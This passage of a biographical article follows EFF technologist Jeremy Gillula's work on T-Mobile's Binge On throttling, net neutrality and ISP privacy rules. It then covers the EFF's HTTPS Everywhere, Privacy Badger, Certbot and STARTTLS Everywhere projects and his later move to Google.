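In June 2016 researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Southern California published a much larger test. Molavi Kakhki, Li and colleagues, in *BingeOn Under the Microscope*, recorded the traffic of real video apps and replayed it from their own server to phones on T-Mobile's network. They used two SIM cards in the same place, one with Binge On enabled and one with it disabled, which gave them the control that the EFF's test lacked. They also replayed each recording with its contents replaced by random bytes, so that T-Mobile's equipment could not recognise it. They ran more than 2,000 replays, almost all in Boston. These are the average speeds for Netflix:

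| Traffic replayed | Binge On disabled | Binge On enabled |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix, readable by the network | 7.7 Mbps | 1.5 Mbps |
| The same number of random bytes | 7.2 Mbps | 7.2 Mbps |

The video was slow only when it was recognisable and Binge On was enabled. In that case, the phone's connection also had to resend about 18% of its packets, compared with less than 0.3% in the other three cases. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues concluded that T-Mobile enforced the limit by discarding traffic that exceeded it. Like the EFF, they found no changes to the video itself.

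They also found that a high-definition (1080p) YouTube video stopped to reload about seven times per minute of playing with Binge On enabled, and almost never with it disabled. When YouTube chose the quality automatically, it settled on 360p, below the 480p that T-Mobile advertised. YouTube had not yet joined Binge On when they ran these tests, so its viewers got slower video that still counted against their data limits.

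The two tests disagreed on one point. When the researchers changed the header that labels a file as video, T-Mobile stopped throttling it, but the EFF's relabelled file had stayed slow. The EFF repeated its test and sent the researchers a log of the traffic. Together they found that T-Mobile's equipment also searched the first packet of each response for the text "mp4", a common video format, which appeared in the EFF's file but not in the researchers'. The EFF's result was correct for its own file, but disguising the file more thoroughly would have avoided the throttling.

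This also casts doubt on what T-Mobile told the EFF in January. When asked whether it was inspecting the content of its customers' communications, T-Mobile said it could detect video-specific patterns without examining "actual content". But the "mp4" text was inside the file, so T-Mobile was searching at least the beginning of the content.

Encryption gave less protection than the EFF's test suggested. A phone opening an HTTPS connection normally sends the name of the server unencrypted, and T-Mobile throttled encrypted YouTube video by looking for the name "googlevideo.com". The EFF's encrypted transfers probably escaped throttling because T-Mobile had no such rule for the EFF's server.

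Because T-Mobile relied on simple text matching, customers could also cheat. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues built a tool that labelled ordinary web requests as requests to HBO's streaming service, and T-Mobile stopped charging for the data. The researchers reported the flaw to T-Mobile and argued that it would be hard to fix, since the company would have to keep adding rules as users found new ways to disguise their traffic.

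### Whether Binge On broke the law

Whether T-Mobile's treatment of video was legal depended on the net neutrality rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. According to Consumerist's *Test Claims To Show T-Mobile's YouTube "Optimization" Is Just Connection Throttling* (2016), the rules had applied since June 2015, and the FCC had the final word on what they meant. They forbade providers to "impair or degrade" lawful traffic on the basis of its content, application or service, with an exception for reasonable network management. Gillula thought T-Mobile was obviously violating the rules. The company singled out video and slowed it regardless of congestion, so he argued that it could not be managing its network.

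Legere answered that customers were in control. Gillula had already addressed this argument in the January post, writing that many customers did not realise Binge On slowed all their video because T-Mobile had buried the fact in the fine print. He wanted T-Mobile to leave Binge On off until a customer had read a clear explanation and chosen it. Customers who wanted the benefit Legere was defending could still have had it.

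In that post, Gillula set aside the harder question of zero-rating itself. According to Reason, the FCC had made no clear judgement on it and planned to consider each programme separately. Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, argued against Binge On in a filing to the FCC. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2016), she said that its technical requirements shut out services that used certain newer protocols, including YouTube, and were especially demanding for start-ups. She also told Fortune that zero-rating in Europe had encouraged operators to introduce or tighten data caps. Speed tests can't resolve that dispute, because it is about how companies will behave over several years.

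T-Mobile changed the programme. According to Google, customers could now turn Binge On off by text message, and video services that T-Mobile could identify could opt out of the slowing. The EFF welcomed the changes but still objected that zero-rating favoured video over other uses of the internet, and that services needed T-Mobile's permission to benefit. Speed Matters' *New report confirms T-Mobile program throttles all video* records that the FCC was still investigating zero-rating in June 2016. The FCC closed its inquiry in February 2017, under a new chairman, without ruling against T-Mobile.

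### Internet providers and their customers' data

In October 2016 the FCC had also adopted privacy rules for internet providers. The rules would have required providers to get a customer's consent before sharing information such as browsing history, app use or location. Congress moved to repeal the rules in March 2017, before they had taken full effect, and Gillula wrote several pieces against the repeal.

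One was a list of five "creepy" practices that providers had already tried. Boing Boing's *What creepy stuff will your ISP do once the FCC allows them* (2017) credits it to him. The list begins with selling customer data to marketers, which some providers were already doing, according to the EFF post. Another item is Verizon's insertion of a tracking tag into its customers' web traffic, which Gillula also described in an opinion article with Ernesto Falcon, the EFF's legislative counsel (Gillula and Falcon, 2017). Any website could read the tag, so anyone could use it to track a customer across the web.

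The tag also meant that advertisers could keep tracking people who deleted their cookies. Websites use cookies, small pieces of data stored in the browser, to recognise returning visitors, so deleting them normally makes a visitor look new. But Verizon added its tag in the network, so clearing the browser did not remove it. An advertiser could match the tag to its old records and restore the deleted cookie, hence the name "zombie cookies".

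Past behaviour like this is good evidence of what providers were able and willing to do, but weaker evidence of what they would do after the repeal, since bad publicity might deter them from repeating it.

In a companion article, Gillula argued that the repeal would also damage security. Bill Moyers's website lists the article under his name, and Common Dreams reprints it as *Five Ways Cybersecurity Will Suffer If Congress Repeals the FCC Privacy Rules* (2017). He defines privacy as control over who has access to information about you, and security as the means of keeping that control. His first example in the EFF version is that a provider must collect browsing histories before it can make money from them, which creates a new target for hackers. This is persuasive about collection, but privacy and security are less closely linked when data is sold, because a company can protect its records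 from hackers and still sell them to marketers. Gillula allows for such cases by writing that you "usually" can't break one without breaking the other.

The main objection to the rules was that they held internet providers to a stricter standard than web companies. Gattuso (2017) argued this for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in *Why Congress Is Right to Reject FCC's Double Standard for Broadband Providers*. Princeton CITP's *Dissecting the (Likely) Forthcoming Repeal of the FCC's Privacy Rulemaking* finds some merit in the objection, since Google and Facebook could share browsing histories without asking. The inconsistency was real, but Verizon's tag suggests a reason for treating providers differently. A provider can add a tag to an unencrypted request between a customer's phone and any website, while Google ordinarily can't do this for sites unrelated to it, even though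 it has trackers on a great many websites.

Critics also thought the EFF was exaggerating the consequences. Next TV's *FCC Rule Repeal Won't Kill Privacy Protections* argues that the FCC would keep its general privacy powers under section 222 of the Communications Act and could write different rules later. The EFF replied, in a post that does not carry Gillula's name, that the method of repeal Congress had chosen made those powers uncertain, and that providers could exploit the uncertainty while the courts resolved it. Congress passed the repeal, and President Trump had approved it by 4 April, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Trump Affirms Congress's Repeal of the FCC's Broadband Privacy Rules* (2017).

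## Directing EFF's software projects and moving to Google

After the repeal, encryption was one of the few defences customers had against the practices on Gillula's list, since a provider can't read or tag a page sent over HTTPS. By January 2019 Gillula was running the EFF team that wrote software to spread HTTPS and block trackers.

The EFF (2019) called him its Tech Projects Director in January 2019, when it advertised his talk that month at ShmooCon, a security conference in Washington. The date of his promotion is unclear. His Common Dreams author page lists him as a senior staff technologist. If that page dates from the article the site reprinted in March 2017, he became director between then and January 2019.

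According to the biography published with his talk *Encrypting the Web Isn't Enough* (Gillula, 2019), Gillula led the team that developed the EFF's public software, including HTTPS Everywhere, Privacy Badger and Certbot. The team also advised the EFF's lawyers and activists, the press and the public on the technical side of policy. Other people had started all three tools before he took over, and Peter Eckersley, who had held the post earlier, had a leading part in each.

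### HTTPS Everywhere

HTTPS Everywhere was a browser extension for websites that offered encryption but didn't use it by default. When someone typed an address without a prefix, the browser normally requested the unencrypted HTTP version. The site could redirect the browser to HTTPS, but the first request had already gone out unprotected. Anyone in control of the network could tamper with the reply and keep the visitor on the unencrypted version.

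The extension avoided this by rewriting the address before the request left the browser. It relied on a long list of rules, many from volunteers, that specified how to convert each site's addresses. Changing "http" to "https" would not have worked everywhere, because some sites had no encrypted version and others kept theirs at a different address. In 2010, for example, Wikipedia's encrypted pages were on a separate server, so the extension had to rebuild the whole link.

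The EFF and the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, released the extension in 2010. Eckersley and Tor's Mike Perry wrote the early version. Micah Lee was maintaining it around 2013, according to the Online News Association's *Micah Lee*, and Bill Budington led it from 2015 to 2018, according to the EFF's staff page. Alexis Hancock took over its development in August 2018, according to her *CV*.

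In its annual report for 2018, the EFF counted over a million daily users of the extension and more than five million downloads that year. The number of daily users is the better measure of its reach, since one person can download an extension several times or abandon it after a day. Neither figure measures how many connections the extension switched to HTTPS. That number was probably falling, because more and more sites were switching visitors to HTTPS themselves.

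The EFF retired HTTPS Everywhere because browsers had made it unnecessary. Firefox added an HTTPS-only mode in late 2020, and Chrome followed in 2021. In this mode the browser tries HTTPS on every site and warns the user before falling back to HTTP, so nobody has to maintain a list of rules. The EFF announced the retirement in September 2021 and ended support in January 2023. Hancock, by then the EFF's director of engineering, managed the shutdown.

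### Privacy Badger

A news page typically loads material from many companies besides the publisher, such as advertisers and analytics firms. Any of these third parties can set a cookie and use it to recognise the reader on every other site that loads its material.

Privacy Badger, which the EFF first released in 2014, blocked third parties based on their behaviour, while most blockers at the time used lists of known advertising servers. Suppose a reader visits a newspaper, a shop and a recipe site, and all three load an invisible image from the same outside server. When Privacy Badger detects that server trying to track the reader on the third site, it starts blocking the server. For many third parties that supply things a page needs, such as maps or videos, the extension lets the content load but blocks the cookies. It doesn't block advertisements that don't track the reader.

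Several people at the EFF built Privacy Badger. The EFF lists it among Cooper Quintin's projects, and Noah Swartz worked on it and Certbot, according to his speaker's biography for *Packaging Let's Encrypt*. DEF CON's *Meet the EFF* (2019) describes Bennett Cyphers as an engineer on Privacy Badger and HTTPS Everywhere.

The EFF's report for 2018 also records that Privacy Badger began to block link tracking by Facebook, Twitter and Google. With link tracking, a click on a search result or a link in a post goes first to the company's own server, which records it and then forwards the browser to the destination. Privacy Badger's original method couldn't catch this because it only counted third-party servers that turned up on several sites. The developers had to write specific code for each company and revise it when the company changed its links.

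Privacy Badger used online learning, like the robots in Gillula's thesis, and this turned out to create a privacy flaw. In 2020 Google security researchers told the EFF that a website could test which servers a visitor's copy of Privacy Badger was blocking. Because each copy had learned from its owner's browsing, the results revealed something about that browsing and could help identify the person. An attacker who controlled 20 servers could also, in principle, deliberately train a copy to block some and not others, giving 2²⁰, or about a million, distinct patterns to use as labels for visitors.

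In October 2020 the EFF switched off this learning by default. An automated browser run by the EFF now visits thousands of sites and learns which third parties track visitors, and every user gets the same list. Users can still turn learning back on in their own copy. The shared list can miss trackers on sites that the automated browser doesn't visit. By August 2026 more than three million people were using Privacy Badger, according to the EFF, and the staff technologist Lena Cohen was working mainly on its development.

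### What happens when a website requests a certificate

HTTPS Everywhere could not help a website that had no encryption. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority issues it, and browsers accept it if they trust that authority. Brad Warren, who develops Certbot, recalls in the EFF's 2019 annual report that getting a certificate was usually a bureaucratic process that could cost hundreds of dollars. The site's operator then had to configure the server and replace the certificate before it expired.

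Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that opened to the public at the end of 2015, made certificates free and automatic. Eckersley founded it with Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla of Mozilla and Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group runs it. Certbot is the EFF's program for obtaining Let's Encrypt certificates. James Kasten, one of Halderman's students, wrote much of its early version. Warren came to the EFF as a summer intern in 2015 and gave up a place at graduate school to keep working on Certbot. The EFF lists Erica Portnoy as another developer, and according to USENIX, Max Hunter managed the engineers who maintained it.

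Suppose the owner of example.org runs Certbot for the first time:

1. Certbot creates a pair of keys for an account with Let's Encrypt. It sends Let's Encrypt the public key and uses the private key to sign its later messages.
2. Certbot requests a certificate for example.org, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random string called a token.
3. Certbot places a small file at an agreed address on example.org. The file contains the token and a hash of the account's public key.
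4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file over ordinary HTTP. If the contents are right, the holder of the account key can evidently control what example.org serves.
5. Certbot creates a separate pair of keys for the website and sends Let's Encrypt the public one. The private key stays on the server.
6. Let's Encrypt signs a certificate that links the website's public key to example.org, and Certbot downloads and installs it.

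According to EFF's *Free SSL Certificates from Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (2022), Certbot can also change the settings of Apache and Nginx, two widely used web servers, so that they redirect HTTP visitors to HTTPS. Warren says the whole process takes under 30 seconds. By default, Certbot renewed the standard 90-day certificate when 30 days remained. A short lifetime limits the damage if someone steals the website's private key, but would be a nuisance without automatic renewal.

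The check proves only that the applicant controls the domain, so a fraudster who registers a misspelling of a bank's name can get a valid certificate for it. The check is also vulnerable because Let's Encrypt has to fetch the file without encryption. An attacker who could divert traffic bound for example.org could supply the right file and get a certificate for that site. Since 2020 Let's Encrypt has repeated the check from several places on the internet, so an attacker now has to divert traffic on several routes at once.

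### How far Certbot spread

In a 2017 talk, Swartz said Certbot had hundreds of thousands of users and described the difficulty of shipping one Python program to servers with different operating systems and package managers. By the end of 2019, according to Warren, Certbot had nearly 2.5 million installations, which maintained HTTPS on more than 20 million websites (one server often hosts many sites). The team released version 1.0 at about the same time, after four years in beta. Some of this growth must have happened under Gillula, but it is hard to say how much because his dates are uncertain.

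Warren also reports that the encrypted share of web traffic rose from 40% before the launch to over 80% in 2019. He credits Certbot and Let's Encrypt with only part of the rise, which seems right. Other companies had begun to offer free certificates, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every HTTP page "not secure", which gave site owners a strong reason to switch. But that pressure would have been much harder on small sites if certificates had still cost hundreds of dollars.

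Certbot was easy to use mainly for people already comfortable running a server. The team ran usability studies to find out which groups it was not serving well, according to NorthSec's *Making it easier for everyone to get Let's Encrypt certificates with Certbot*. Certbot remains in active development. DEF CON's *Ask EFF* (2025) names Hancock as its manager, and the EFF's staff page in August 2026 listed Will Greenberg among its developers.

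### From websites to email

Gillula's ShmooCon talk was about STARTTLS Everywhere, a project to do for mail servers what Certbot had done for web servers. The project began in 2014, and Sydney Li, a staff technologist, relaunched it in 2018.

Mail servers pass messages to each other using a protocol from an era when nobody expected hostile networks. STARTTLS is an addition that lets two servers switch to an encrypted connection. The receiving server first has to announce that it supports encryption, but the announcement is unencrypted, so an attacker on the route can delete it. The sending server then usually delivers the message in plain text, as it would to a server that doesn't support encryption. Many sending servers also didn't check certificates, so an attacker could impersonate the recipient's server.

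The EFF responded with a list of mail domains known to support secure delivery. A sending server that used the list could refuse to deliver to those domains without encryption and a valid certificate. Li's team built tools to help small operators use the list, and a website where they could test their servers and apply to join the list.

A central list is hard to scale to the whole internet, and in the EFF's report for 2018, Li wanted large providers to adopt a new standard called MTA-STS as well. Under MTA-STS, each domain publishes its own security policy, and sending servers store a copy. The standard is weak at first contact, when the sending server has no copy yet and an attacker can block the download. The EFF's list could protect that first contact for the domains on it, leaving MTA-STS to protect the many others. Gmail was the first large provider to adopt the standard. The EFF's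 project still needed mail administrators to take part, and they were invited in the announcement of Gillula's talk to come and give feedback.

### Jon Callas and the move to Google

That talk, on 20 January 2019, is the last dated public record of Gillula as director. The EFF later announced that Jon Callas was joining to direct its technology projects. Callas is a cryptographer who had been chief scientist of the company behind the email encryption program PGP and had worked on disk encryption at Apple. The announcement is undated, but it refers to the EFF's founding 30 years earlier, which suggests a date of about 2020. Gillula had probably left the post by then.

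The Mac Observer's *Former Apple Employee Jon Callas Joins EFF as Technology Projects Director* gives Callas the title that Gillula had held. Neither account mentions Gillula, so someone else may have run the team between them.

Gillula's next known job was as a privacy engineer at Google, according to a Caltech alumni profile about how protecting personal data became a priority for him. The profile is undated, so it is unclear whether he still holds the job in December 2026. Privacy engineers generally work on how much data a product collects, who inside the company can see it and when the company deletes it.

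Gillula moved to a company that the EFF opposed on tracking but largely agreed with on encryption. Google makes most of its money from advertising, and the EFF's Privacy Badger blocks some of its tracking. But Chrome's warning labels probably led many site owners to get the free certificates that Certbot installs. Gillula's job title doesn't show whether his own work at Google has reduced the data it collects.
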